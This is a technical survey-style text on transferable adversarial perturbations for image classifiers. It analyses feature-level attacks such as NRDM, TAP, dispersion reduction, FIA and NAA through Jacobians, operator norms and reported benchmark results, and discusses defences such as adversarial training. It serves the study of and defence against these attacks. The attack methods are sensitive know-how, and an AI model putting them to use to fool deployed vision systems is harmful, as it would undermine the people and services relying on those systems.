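Because NRDM needs no labels, the same procedure works against networks that do not classify whole images. Perturbations computed from VGG-16 features were tested on RetinaNet, which draws boxes around the objects in a photograph. They lowered its mean average precision, a score that reflects both missed objects and false alarms, from 53.78% to 22.75% at a budget of 8 and to 5.16% at 16. The accuracy of SegNet-Basic, which assigns a class to every pixel of a street scene, fell from 79.70% to 52.48% and 32.59% at the same budgets. The NRDM paper reports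 no other attack on these two tasks, so its results show that the perturbations transfer across tasks, but not that they transfer better than those of other attacks.

Simple filters offered little protection. JPEG compression at quality 75 raised Inception-v3's accuracy under NRDM from 5.1% to 5.4%. Total variation minimisation, the strongest smoothing tested, raised it to 24.0% but reduced accuracy on clean images from 95.3% to 88.8%.

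Output attacks have improved a great deal since then. OPS, a 2025 method, applies randomly chosen transformations to the image at each iteration. When Tao, Dai and colleagues ran it from ResNet-50 with the same budget of 16, it fooled ordinary Inception-v3 in 98.2% of cases and the ensemble-trained version in 96.8%. NRDM's lead over output attacks in 2018 is therefore weak evidence of which kind transfers better today.

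Results on small images were mixed from the start. With full access to an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and a budget of 8, NRDM reduced accuracy from 85.44% to 11.92%, while I-FGSM reduced it to 2.52%. On an MNIST network, with a budget of 76.5, NRDM reduced accuracy to 4.39% and I-FGSM to 40.66%. The MNIST comparison overstates NRDM's advantage because I-FGSM did surprisingly badly. Goodfellow and colleagues had fooled their undefended MNIST network far more often with a single step.

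The adversarially trained networks of Mądry and colleagues lost little accuracy. Perturbations computed on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network reduced the accuracy of the adversarially trained one from 87.62% to 86.99%, and on MNIST accuracy fell from 98.40% to 97.56%. Attacks on the output were only slightly more effective, with FGSM reducing accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 85.54%. All these attacks used gradients from undefended networks, so they did not target the features of the adversarially trained ones.

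## What the iteration maximises: the linear approximation

An attacker who runs the iteration knows that each step follows a gradient, but not how close the result is to the best one possible. For small budgets, a linear approximation of the network helps to judge this. It uses the Jacobian of layer $k$, a matrix $J$ with one row for each activation and one column for each pixel value. (From here on, $J$ always means this matrix and never the loss.) Each entry is the rate at which one activation changes as one pixel value changes, measured at the clean image. A small perturbation then changes the activations by about $J\delta$, and the squared feature distance is

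$$D(\delta)\approx\|J\delta\|_2^2=\delta^{\top}M\delta,\qquad M=J^{\top}J.$$

In the two-pixel example the approximation is exact at a budget of 0.1, because no ReLU switches, and the matrices are

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\2&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad M=\begin{pmatrix}5&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

For the VGG-16 layer that NRDM attacks, $J$ has 802,816 rows and 150,528 columns, so storing it would take about 480 gigabytes. The attack never needs the whole matrix, because a forward pass gives the change in the activations, approximately $J\delta$, and backpropagation multiplies that change by $J^{\top}$.

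The attacker now maximises $\|J\delta\|_2$ within the L-infinity ball. The maximum is $\epsilon$ times the infinity-to-2 operator norm of $J$. This norm is the largest factor by which $J$ can magnify a perturbation, measuring the perturbation by its largest absolute entry and the resulting change in the activations by its Euclidean length.

### Why the maximum is at a corner

If all entries of $\delta$ except one are fixed, $\|J\delta\|_2^2$ is an upward-opening parabola in the remaining entry $\delta_i$, or a constant, because the coefficient of $\delta_i^2$ is $M_{ii}$, the squared length of a column of $J$. On an interval, such a function is largest at one of the two ends. An attacker could therefore move the entries to $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ one at a time without lowering the objective. This ends at a corner of the ball, where every pixel value has changed by the full budget, so at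 least one corner is a maximum.

A 224×224 colour image gives the ball $2^{150{,}528}$ corners, far too many to try. There is probably no efficient general method for finding the best one either. *Matrix P-norms are NP-hard to approximate if p ≠ 1,2,∞* (Hendrickx and Olshevsky, 2009) shows this through a link to the maximum cut problem, which starts from a set of points, some of which are joined by lines, and asks for a division into two groups with as many lines as possible running between them. Let $J$ have a column for each point and a row for each line, with $+1$ and $-1$ at the line's two ends and zeros elsewhere. With $\epsilon=1$, each corner of the ball assigns every point $+1$ or $-1$, which divides the points into two groups. A line between the groups contributes $(\pm2)^2=4$ to $\|J\delta\|_2^2$, and a line within a group contributes nothing. The best corner therefore gives the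 maximum cut, which no efficient algorithm can find unless P = NP.

The norm is also hard to approximate. *Tight Hardness of the Non-commutative Grothendieck Problem* (Briët, Regev and Saket, 2014) proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than about 80% of the norm, again unless P = NP. (The paper states this for the 2-to-1 norm, which equals the infinity-to-2 norm of the transposed matrix.) Semidefinite programming does guarantee 80%, but for an ImageNet image it would have to solve for a matrix with 23 billion entries. These results concern the hardest matrices, and the Jacobians of trained networks may be easier, but an attacker still can't assume that a fast iteration has found the best corner.

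### A power method with signs

The gradient of $\delta^{\top}M\delta$ is $2M\delta$. If the step size is at least $2\epsilon$, each sign step carries every pixel value to an edge of the ball or beyond it, and the clamp leaves it at the edge. The iteration becomes

$$\delta_{t+1}=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(M\delta_t)=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(J^{\top}J\delta_t).$$

NRDM's steps of $\epsilon$ come close to this, although a pixel value that must cross the whole ball needs two of them. The update resembles the power method, a standard way to find the largest singular value $\sigma$ of a matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector's Euclidean length. The power method also multiplies by $J^{\top}J$ repeatedly, but rescales the vector after each round, whereas the attack keeps only the signs.

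The convexity argument for large steps already showed that no sign step lowers the feature distance while the layer stays linear. Multiplying out also gives the size of the gain. If $Q(\delta)=\delta^{\top}M\delta$ and $\delta'$ is the next perturbation, then

$$Q(\delta')=Q(\delta)+2\,(M\delta)\cdot(\delta'-\delta)+\|J(\delta'-\delta)\|_2^2.$$

In the two-pixel example, a step from $(0.02,-0.01)$ to $(0.1,-0.1)$ gives 0.0026 + 0.0248 + 0.0626 = 0.09. Most of the gain comes from the last term, which a purely linear objective would not have.

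When a pixel value with a nonzero gradient entry moves, the middle term is positive and the objective rises, so the iteration cannot return to an earlier image. The cycles that Doldo and colleagues found in output attacks therefore cannot occur when the attack maximises a feature distance and the linear approximation is exact. If a hidden-layer attack cycles, it must have left the region where the layer is linear.

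Felzenszwalb and Lee (2025), in *Projected Subgradient Ascent for Convex Maximization*, proved more generally that steps of any size never lower a convex function on a closed convex set. Their steps follow the gradient rather than its sign, but on a box they become sign updates as the step size goes to infinity. They also showed that the iteration approaches points where following the gradient gives no further improvement, without the shrinking steps that this method needs to minimise a convex function. They stress that such a point need not be the global maximum.

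The corner $(0.1,0.1)$ in the two-pixel example shows how this happens. As the second pixel's change falls from 0.1 to −0.1 while the first stays at 0.1, the objective drops from 0.05 to 0.045 and then climbs to 0.09. The iteration uses only the gradient at the corner, which points outwards, so it never crosses the dip.

The ordinary power method avoids this problem because it keeps the relative sizes of the entries. Starting from the same noise that led the attack to the poor corner, $(0.02,0.03)$, three multiplications by $M$ give $(0.07,0.04)$, $(0.31,0.01)$ and $(1.54,-0.29)$. The signs of the last vector match the best corner. Each multiplication takes about as much computation as a step of the attack, so a few of them can be used to choose the starting point for one of the restarts without much extra computation. For a large matrix, however, the signs of the top singular vector may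 not give the best corner.

### Two yardsticks

Random noise gives a baseline for judging a result. Let each pixel value move by $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ with equal probability, independently of the others, and let $r$ be the vector of these signs. The products $r_ir_j$ for two different pixel values average to zero, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon Jr\|_2^2=\epsilon^2\sum_i M_{ii}=\epsilon^2\|J\|_F^2.$$

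The squared Frobenius norm $\|J\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of all entries of $J$. A tester can estimate it without computing it directly, by adding random signs to the image, measuring the feature distance and averaging over several draws. Noise drawn uniformly from the ball gives an average only a third as large, because its values are mostly smaller than $\epsilon$.

The largest singular value supplies an upper limit. A perturbation of $n$ pixel values within the budget has a Euclidean length of at most $\epsilon\sqrt n$, and $J$ stretches it by at most $\sigma$, so

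$$\|J\delta\|_2^2\le\epsilon^2 n\,\sigma^2.$$

In the two-pixel example the squared Frobenius norm is 7 and $\sigma^2$ is about 5.30.

| Perturbation, budget 0.1 | Squared feature distance |
|---|---|
| Attack, poor corner | 0.05 |
| Random signs, average | 0.07 |
| Attack, best corner | 0.09 |
| Upper bound | 0.106 |

The attack can therefore end below the average for random noise. The bound cannot be reached here, because that would require a top singular vector whose entries all have the same size.

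An attack can improve on random noise far less at a hidden layer than at the output. For a single class score, $J$ has one row, the gradient $g$. Random signs change the score by an average squared amount of $\epsilon^2\sum_i g_i^2$, and the attack changes it by $\epsilon^2(\sum_i|g_i|)^2$. If all the gradient entries have the same size, the attack's squared change is $n$ times that of noise, or 150,528 times for an ImageNet image. If a layer instead stretched all directions equally, no perturbation would do better than random signs. Real hidden layers lie between these extremes, so a large feature distance is hard to interpret without knowing the distance that noise produces.

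One case close to the second extreme is a convolutional layer with random weights and no ReLU, which Daniely and Mehalel (2026) studied in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*. If the layer has sufficiently more input channels than output channels, its singular values almost certainly all lie between two fixed positive constants, whatever the image size. So for a given ratio of channels, an attack on one such layer can beat random signs by at most a constant factor. A much larger advantage in a real network must come from something this case leaves out, such as training, depth or ReLUs.

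### One perturbation for many images

The linear approximation also makes it possible to attack many images at once. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, stacked the hidden-layer Jacobians of 64 images into one tall matrix and looked for a single perturbation that this matrix magnifies as much as possible. They used a power method published by David Boyd in 1974. Under an L-infinity limit its update is

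$$v\leftarrow\mathrm{sign}\big(J^{\top}\psi_q(Jv)\big),$$

where $\psi_q$ raises the size of each entry to the power $q-1$ and keeps its sign. With $q=2$ this is the sign update above. Khrulkov and Oseledets mostly used $q=10$, which gives much more weight to the activations that change most. Boyd's method has no rigorous guarantee for matrices with entries of both signs, as *Estimating the matrix p → q norm* (2023) notes, but in their experiments about 60 rounds were enough for good accuracy.

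They scaled each perturbation to a budget of 10 out of 255 and added it to all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. For each network they chose the most effective of the layers they tested. The table gives the fooling rates.

| Perturbation computed on | Tested on VGG-16 | Tested on VGG-19 | Tested on ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 52% | 48% | 41% |
| VGG-19 | 60% | 60% | 47% |
| ResNet-50 | 39% | 38% | 44% |

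The perturbation from VGG-19 fooled both other networks more often than their own perturbations did. Just 16 images were enough to reach a fooling rate of 56% on VGG-19. The best-known earlier method, from *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016), uses the network's decision boundary instead of a hidden layer. Khrulkov and Oseledets report that this method needs about 3,000 images to reach a similar rate. In their test, it reached about 20% with 128 images after ten minutes, while they estimated that their own method would reach 60% in about one minute.

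These results partly support the approximation, because directions computed from Jacobians at clean images remained effective at a budget of 10, even on images not used to compute them. But the experiment counted changed predictions and did not compare $J\delta$ with the actual change in the layer. It also showed that a larger norm does not necessarily mean more errors. In VGG-16, the singular value for one deeper layer was over five times that of the best layer (6,283 against 1,166), yet its perturbation fooled the network slightly less often (50% against 52%). Part of the difference in singular values may reflect the scale of the activations, which varies between layers.

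### Adversarial training and the operator norm

A defender can use the same mathematics to reduce the norm. In *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) proved that adversarial training is equivalent to penalising the operator norm of the Jacobian at each training image, provided that no ReLU switches anywhere in the ball and the attack takes infinitely large steps. The attack they considered maximises the distance between the class scores of the clean and the perturbed image. Under these conditions it is exactly the power method that computes the norm. The theorem concerns class scores, but the same algebra applies to $F_k$.

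The researchers tested whether the link still holds when these conditions fail. They trained networks with seven convolutional layers on CIFAR-10, using ordinary cross-entropy attacks with ten finite steps. For an L-infinity budget of 8/255, the adversarially trained network was 82.9% accurate on clean images and the network trained with the norm penalty 83.0%, compared with 93.5% after ordinary training. The two defended networks resisted PGD about equally well. The evidence for the link is this similar resistance, since the researchers tuned the strength of the penalty to make the clean accuracies match.

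Roth and colleagues also computed the Jacobian of the last hidden layer for 200 test images. Perturbations from output attacks aligned strongly with its top singular vectors, the directions in which small changes move that layer most. Adversarial training made the largest singular values much smaller, so in these networks a defence defined only in terms of the output also made the last hidden layer less sensitive. The measurements do not cover earlier layers.

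The power method also helps explain why training on FGSM images gives little protection against PGD. FGSM's single gradient step corresponds to one round of the power method, which is usually not enough to find the most sensitive direction.

### Multiplying the norms of the layers

For a deep network, it is tempting to estimate $\sigma$ from the weights alone. The Jacobian is a product of matrices,

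$$J=\Phi_k W_k\,\Phi_{k-1}W_{k-1}\cdots\Phi_1W_1,$$

where $W_\ell$ holds the weights of layer $\ell$ and $\Phi_\ell$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active ReLU and a 0 for each inactive one. (Pooling would add further matrices.) No matrix can stretch a vector by more than its largest singular value, and $\Phi_\ell$ never stretches anything, so

$$\sigma(J)\le\sigma(W_1)\,\sigma(W_2)\cdots\sigma(W_k).$$

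This bound is valid for every possible image, but it is usually far too high because it assumes that the direction each layer stretches most is also the one the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer multiplies its two inputs by 3 and 0.5, and the next multiplies them by 0.5 and 3. Each has a norm of 3, so the bound is 9, yet together they multiply both inputs by only 1.5. These overestimates multiply with depth. For AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) reports a bound of 36 million and describes it as probably well above the true value.

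The bound also doesn't account for the activations that ReLUs set to zero. Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, point out that it holds for any activation function that doesn't increase distances, so it doesn't use the fact that a ReLU's slope is always between 0 and 1. They derive tighter bounds that use this fact and carry information from one layer to the next. But even a perfect bound of this type would cover all possible inputs, including those far from any real photograph, where the network may be much more sensitive.

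Roth and colleagues trained another network with a penalty on the norms of its weight matrices, which lowers the bound for all inputs. The penalty barely changed the singular values measured at real images and gave little protection against attacks. Computing $\sigma$ at a particular image with the power method is therefore a better way to judge an attack on that image than using the bound.

### Where the approximation fails

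In the two-pixel example, exact linearity ends once the budget exceeds 1/6, because the second unit can then switch off. VGG-16 has about 12 million ReLU units up to the layer that NRDM attacks, and for any image some are close to zero. At the usual budgets, exact linearity therefore almost never holds across the whole ball. The linear approximation is good only if the Jacobian stays roughly the same across the ball.

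How well the linear approximation holds depends on how the network was trained. Roth and colleagues compared the actual change in the last hidden layer with $J\delta$ at increasing distances from the clean image. For adversarially trained networks, the two stayed close throughout the ball used in training. Ordinarily trained networks departed from linearity at much smaller distances, and their largest singular value rose as the image moved away from the clean one, so the bound $\epsilon^2n\sigma^2$, computed at the clean image, can be too low. Sabour and colleagues also tested linearity for their attack, which uses a guide image.

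In some networks, the linear approximation holds far enough to matter. Daniely and Mehalel proved that in random convolutional networks of fixed depth that sort images into two classes, a single gradient step changes the predicted class with a probability of at least 95%. The step's magnitude is smaller than the image's by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of pixel values. Over the distance needed, the gradient changes by at most about a third. The proof requires smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU, although they conjecture that similar ideas would work for it. It also concerns the class score of an untrained network, so it does not show how far the approximation holds at a hidden layer of a trained one.

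A tester can use two extra forward passes to check whether the linear approximation holds for a finished perturbation. If the layer is close to linear, reversing the perturbation leaves the squared distance unchanged and halving it divides the squared distance by four. In the two-pixel example with a budget of 0.4, the approximation predicts 1.44 for the perturbation $(-0.4,0.4)$, but the true value is 0.25. Reversing the perturbation gives 1.44, and halving it still gives 0.25.

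## Choosing the measure of divergence

NRDM moves a layer's activations as far as possible in Euclidean distance, but the same iteration works with any differentiable function of the layer. Write $a=F_k(x)$ for the clean activations, $b=F_k(x')$ for those of the perturbed image and $L(b)$ for the objective. By the chain rule, the gradient behind each sign step is

$$\nabla_{x'}L=J(x')^{\top}w,\qquad w_i=\frac{\partial L}{\partial b_i}.$$

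The network determines $J$, and the objective determines only the weights $w$, one per activation. Raising an activation with a large positive weight helps the attack a great deal. Two objectives with the same weights produce the same attack, so the weights are convenient for comparing objectives.

### Euclidean, cosine and Kullback-Leibler

The squared Euclidean distance has the weights $w_i=2(b_i-a_i)$. The attack therefore pushes each activation further in the direction it has already moved, and activations that respond strongly to the pixels soon dominate, whether or not later layers use them. The sum of absolute differences has the weights $\mathrm{sign}(b_i-a_i)$, so every activation that has moved counts equally.

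Cosine distance compares only the directions of the two lists of activations:

$$L=1-\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|},\qquad w=\frac{1}{\|b\|}\left(\cos\theta\,\frac{b}{\|b\|}-\frac{a}{\|a\|}\right),$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $a$ and $b$. Multiplying all activations by the same positive number leaves it unchanged. After a ReLU no activation is negative, so the distance cannot exceed 1, which it reaches when no unit is active for both images.

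The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares two probability distributions, so the attacker first has to turn the activations into one. If they are non-negative, dividing by their sum is enough:

$$p_i=\frac{a_i}{\sum_j a_j},\quad q_i=\frac{b_i}{\sum_j b_j},\qquad L=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i},\qquad w_i=\frac{1-p_i/q_i}{\sum_j b_j}.$$

When a unit that was active in the clean image approaches zero, $p_i/q_i$ grows without limit, and the attack concentrates on pushing that unit to zero. The divergence is infinite if the unit reaches exactly zero, so a program needs to add a small constant to every activation. Swapping $p$ and $q$ gives an objective that favours activating units that were inactive in the clean image.

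The result also depends on what the distribution ranges over. Normalising one feature map over its positions keeps where a pattern appears but discards how strongly it appears. If an attack dimmed the whole map to a tenth of its strength, the divergence would be zero. Normalising over the channels at one position keeps the mix of patterns there, but a faint patch of sky then counts as much as the object. Normalising over the whole layer ignores only a scaling factor common to all activations, as cosine distance does. A softmax has the simple weights $q_i-p_i$, but it ignores any constant added to all activations and gives nearly all the probability to the few largest. An activation 10 units above another gets about 22,000 times as much probability.

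The two-pixel network from earlier shows how much these choices matter. Its clean activations are 1.0 and 0.5, and the table lists the four corners of the ball for a budget of 0.1.

| Perturbation | Activations | Squared Euclidean | Cosine | KL, divided by sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | 1.2, 0.6 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| (−0.1, −0.1) | 0.8, 0.4 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.1, −0.1) | 1.0, 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.022 | 0.026 |
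| (−0.1, 0.1) | 1.0, 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.035 | 0.082 |

At the first two corners, both activations change by the same factor, which cosine distance and KL divergence do not detect. This can be an advantage, because if the later layers added no constants, multiplying a whole layer by 1.2 would multiply every class score by 1.2 and leave the predicted class unchanged. Real networks do add constants, so scaling a layer can still affect the prediction. TRAP, an attack that Wang and colleagues describe in their 2026 survey, accounts for changes in both direction and scale by combining cosine similarity with a term for relative magnitude.

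The gradients of cosine distance and KL divergence vanish at the clean image, like that of Euclidean distance, so attacks that use them also have to start from noise.

### Several layers at once: TAP

When an attack sums the distances of several layers, their relative scale matters. Suppose a pixel value has a gradient entry of 0.3 for one layer's squared distance and −0.1 for another's. The sum is positive, so the attack raises the value. If the second layer's activations were twice as large, its squared distance would be four times as large, its entry would be −0.4, and the attack would lower the value.

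But the scale of a layer's activations may be arbitrary. In a ReLU network, doubling one layer's weights and biases and halving the next layer's weights leaves every class score unchanged. An attack on the unscaled sum could then produce a different perturbation even though the network computes the same function.

In 2018 Zhou, Hou and colleagues, in *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, proposed an attack that has to deal with this problem, since it normally adds up the distances of all layers. The attack, known as TAP, maximises

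$$\ell(x',y)+\lambda\sum_k\big\|T(F_k(x'))-T(F_k(x))\big\|_2+\eta\sum_i\big|R_i(x'-x)\big|.$$

The first term is the cross-entropy loss, with the network's own prediction in place of the true label. For the second term, the attack rescales each layer's activations to run from 0 to 1, which cancels any common factor. But a single very large activation can squeeze all the others close to zero. The function $T$ counteracts this by replacing each activation with its square root, keeping the sign. A rise from 0.04 to 0.09 then counts as 0.1, while an equal rise from 1.00 to 1.05 counts as only 0.025. Zhou and colleagues tried exponents from 0 to 2 and found that 0.5 worked best.

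The third term favours smooth perturbations. $R$ averages the perturbation over each 3×3 block of pixels, so changes of opposite sign cancel. A block in which every value rises by $\epsilon$ contributes $\epsilon$, while a chequerboard of $+\epsilon$ and $-\epsilon$ contributes $\epsilon/9$. The reasoning is that convolutions average out fine-grained noise layer by layer, so little of it reaches the output.

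TAP starts from the clean image, where the second and third terms provide no useful gradient, so its first step is an ordinary output attack. The feature distance takes effect from the second step. The square root has an infinite slope at zero, so an implementation needs a small constant there. After five steps of $\epsilon/5$, the attack takes the sign of each pixel value's total change and moves the value by the full budget in that direction. The published pseudocode reverses this last sign, which would undo the attack on the cross-entropy term.

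With a budget of 16 and Inception-v3 as the source, TAP reduced the accuracy of Inception-v4 to 22.1%, compared with 47.3% for MI-FGSM and 67.7% for basic iteration. With VGG-16 as the source, TAP was slightly worse than basic iteration, at 28.1% against 24.5%. The step settings of these attacks may differ, because TAP ran for five steps and basic iteration used a software library's defaults.

Switching the terms on and off within TAP, with Inception-v3 as the source, is a cleaner test. Adding the feature distance to the cross-entropy loss lowered accuracy a great deal on ordinary networks but only slightly on adversarially trained ones. The smoothness term lowered accuracy on all four adversarially trained networks but slightly weakened the attack against two ordinary ones, Inception-v4 and Inception-ResNet-v2. Zhou and colleagues chose $\lambda=0.05$ and $\eta=1000$ as a compromise between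 the two groups. They tuned these values on separate images but on the same target networks, which an attacker without access to the targets could not do.

One explanation for why the feature term helps is vanishing gradients. In a deep network, the gradient of the loss becomes extremely small by the time it reaches the pixels. This explanation is weak for an attack that uses only the gradient's sign, because the size of an entry doesn't affect its sign unless the entry is small enough to round to zero. It is more likely that the feature term helps by changing the direction of the gradient.

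### Reducing the spread of a layer

An attacker can also do without the clean activations. Lu, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction*, minimise the standard deviation of a layer's activations, by analogy with lowering the contrast of a photograph until nothing in it is recognisable. For $N$ activations with mean $\bar b$,

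$$L=\sqrt{\tfrac1N\sum_i(b_i-\bar b)^2},\qquad w_i=\frac{b_i-\bar b}{N\,L}.$$

Because the attacker minimises $L$, activations above the mean fall and those below it rise. An earlier version, *Enhancing Cross-task Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction* (2019), notes that the optimum is a layer in which every activation has the same value. The gradient at the clean image is zero only if the layer is already uniform, so the attack needs no noise. In the two-pixel network, the attack moves directly to the corner $(0.1,-0.1)$, where the standard deviation falls from 0.25 to 0.10. The objective does not depend on an activation's position or channel. If two channels swapped their contents, later layers would receive different input, but the standard deviation would stay the same.

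Lu and colleagues support the idea with a simplified network whose class scores are weighted sums of the activations $a$. If $u$ holds the weights for the correct class, a small step that reduces the spread of $a$ changes that class's score by a negative multiple of $\mathrm{Cov}(u,a)/\mathrm{Std}(a)$. They argue that for a correctly classified image, $u$ and $a$ are well aligned and the covariance is positive, so the score falls.

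This explains a lower score but not a wrong answer, because the scores of other classes may fall too. If the weights of every class add up to the same total, moving all activations towards their mean by the same proportion shrinks all the differences between scores equally and preserves their order. The predicted class in such a network can therefore change only because a limited pixel change reduces the spread unevenly.

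Dispersion reduction uses no labels or class scores, so Lu and colleagues tested it across tasks. They computed perturbations on three image classifiers with a budget of 16 and tried them on five object detectors with two collections of photographs, for a total of 30 combinations. Dispersion reduction was the best attack in 25 of them. It lowered the detectors' mean average precision to 12.8 on average, while TI-DIM, the strongest output attack tested, lowered it to 16.7.

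That gap of 3.9 points overstates the advantage of dispersion reduction, which used 100 steps of size 4. The figure of 16.7 averages two sets of runs, one of which used only 20 steps of size 1.6. The paper's figures for the TI-DIM runs with the same settings as dispersion reduction average 14.7, so the real advantage is 1.9 points. All the competing attacks target the output, so the experiment does not show whether reducing the spread works better than increasing a distance.

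In a smaller test on Google's commercial image-recognition service, dispersion reduction perturbations generated on VGG-16 reduced labelling accuracy to 23%, compared with 41% for MI-FGSM. Dispersion reduction used a different optimiser, Adam, in that test, so the gap can't be attributed to the objective alone.

### Weighting activations by importance

Distance and spread treat all activations alike, although some support the predicted class and others count against it. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021) argue in *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks* that this makes a perturbation overfit to the source network. A network learns features of the object, which other networks also learn, and noisy features of its own. An attack that distorts all of them uses part of its allowed perturbation on the noisy ones.

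Their method, the Feature Importance-aware Attack (FIA), gives each activation a weight before the attack begins. The obvious candidate is the gradient of the correct class's score $z_y$ with respect to that activation, but such gradients are noisy and often large in the background. FIA therefore makes 30 copies of the clean image, deletes a random 30% of the pixels in each and averages the gradients:

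$$\Delta\;\propto\;\sum_{n=1}^{30}\frac{\partial z_y}{\partial F_k}\Big|_{x\odot M_n},\qquad \min_{x'}\ \sum_i\Delta_i\,F_k(x')_i,$$

where each $M_n$ is a random mask of zeros and ones. Deleting pixels disturbs fine detail but leaves the overall shape of the object, so the weights that survive the averaging should belong to the object. Minimising the sum lowers activations with positive weights and raises those with negative ones. For defended networks, a deletion rate of 10% worked better. At 50% the copies lost too much structure and the attack became much weaker.

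The weights $\Delta$ stay fixed during the attack, so the gradient does not vanish at the clean image. Where the layer is linear, the objective is $\Delta\cdot(a+J\delta)$, and its exact minimum is at the corner $-\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(J^{\top}\Delta)$, so the attack cannot get stuck at a poor corner as it can with a distance objective.

By the same formula, FIA is close to an output attack. If $\Delta$ were the plain gradient at the clean image, $J^{\top}\Delta$ would be the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels, and the first step would be FGSM applied to that score. FIA instead averages the gradient over masked copies of the image and keeps the upper layers' gradient fixed as the image changes. It also needs the class label, unlike NRDM and dispersion reduction.

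Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks*, object that a gradient can be zero for an activation that matters. Suppose that a class score rises with an activation until the activation reaches 1, and then stays flat. At an activation of 2 the gradient is zero, yet the whole score depends on that activation. Their Neuron Attribution-based Attack (NAA) avoids the problem by following the image as it brightens from black ($t=0$) to the clean image ($t=1$) and recording how much of the rise in the score passes through each activation:

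$$A_j=\int_0^1\frac{\partial z_y}{\partial F_{k,j}}(tx)\;\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial F_{k,j}}{\partial x_i}(tx)\;dt.$$

These attributions add up to the difference between the scores of the clean image and the black one. In the example above, if the activation rises evenly from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for half the path and 0 for the rest. Multiplying the average gradient of 0.5 by the change of 2 gives an attribution of 1, the full score.

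Computing the second factor exactly would take a separate gradient for every activation, or nearly a million per step. Zhang and colleagues assume instead that the two factors are uncorrelated along the path, which separates the integral into a product:

$$A_j\approx\big(F_k(x)_j-F_k(0)_j\big)\cdot G_j,\qquad G_j=\frac1{30}\sum_{m=1}^{30}\frac{\partial z_y}{\partial F_{k,j}}\Big(\frac{m}{30}x\Big).$$

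The attacker replaces $F_k(x)$ with $F_k(x')$ and minimises the sum. Since $F_k(0)$ and $G$ are constants, this is equivalent to minimising $\sum_j G_jF_k(x')_j$, which has the same form as FIA's objective. The two methods differ only in that FIA averages the gradient over randomly masked copies of the image, while NAA averages it over darkened ones. Zhang and colleagues also tried emphasising large, small, positive or negative attributions, but treating all of them equally worked best. *DANAA* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) later replaced the straight path from black with a curved one chosen by an adversarial procedure.

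### A recent variant for hyperspectral images

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability for Hyperspectral Image Classification*, combine a distance with a cheaper kind of importance weight. Hyperspectral images record dozens or hundreds of wavelength bands instead of three colours, and classifiers use them to identify crops or building materials from the air. For a layer with channels $c$, the weighted feature divergence is

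$$L=\sum_c W_c\,\frac{\sum_i(b_{c,i}-1.2\,a_{c,i})^2}{\sum_i\big(|b_{c,i}|+1.2\,|a_{c,i}|\big)},\qquad W_c=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(a_c)}{\sum_{c'}\mathrm{Var}(a_{c'})}.$$

The weight $W_c$ is the channel's share of the layer's total variance, on the theory that channels with high variance carry non-robust features tied to the true class. Computing it requires no label or extra gradient, but it favours channels with large activations. Doubling the activations of one channel among many quadruples its variance and doubles its fraction, so its term grows about eightfold, compared with fourfold for the squared Euclidean distance.

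The factor of 1.2 determines the direction of the attack. At the clean image, every active unit is below its reference value, so the distance is already positive and the gradient pushes all active units down without any starting noise. In the two-pixel network, a plain squared distance with this factor leads to the corner $(-0.1,-0.1)$, where both activations fall by 20%. Such uniform dimming does not change the cosine distance, and later layers may be partly insensitive to it.

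The full attack adds a small cross-entropy term and applies random transformations to blocks of the image, across both space and wavelength. On images of Houston, with ResNet-18 as the source, 20 steps and a budget of 0.03, MI-FGSM reduced the accuracy of VGG-19 from 98.7% to 54.0%, SIA reduced it to 35.2%, and the full attack reduced it to 31.9%. SIA is an earlier method that transforms blocks in space only and uses no feature distance. The gain over SIA is only about three points, and the transformations across wavelengths may account for part of it.

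### Comparisons on equal terms

Zhang and colleagues ran several of these objectives, each with a budget of 16, ten steps of size 1.6, and momentum. The table gives success rates for perturbations computed on Inception-v3. FDA stands for Feature Disruptive Attack.

| Attack | Inception-v3 (source) | Inception-v4 | ResNet-v2-152 | Inception-v3, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 100.0% | 41.1% | 32.7% | 22.9% |
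| FDA | 81.3% | 42.9% | 35.4% | 19.3% |
| NRDM | 90.9% | 61.3% | 50.8% | 26.6% |
| FIA | 98.3% | 83.2% | 71.6% | 53.3% |
| NAA | 98.1% | 85.0% | 77.1% | 61.5% |

Using importance weights helps much more than choosing between FIA's and NAA's methods of computing them. This agrees with an ablation by Wang, Guo and colleagues, in which averaged gradients clearly outperformed both the raw gradient and an unweighted sum of absolute differences.

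Ten steps may be too few for NRDM, however. Naseer and colleagues found that with 100 steps on VGG-16, NRDM beat MI-FGSM against Inception-v3. In the ten-step test of Wang, Guo and colleagues, which uses the same layer and budget, MI-FGSM did better, fooling Inception-v3 in 80.3% of cases compared with 73.6% for NRDM. One likely reason is that ten steps of 1.6 leave no extra distance for correcting a start in the wrong direction.

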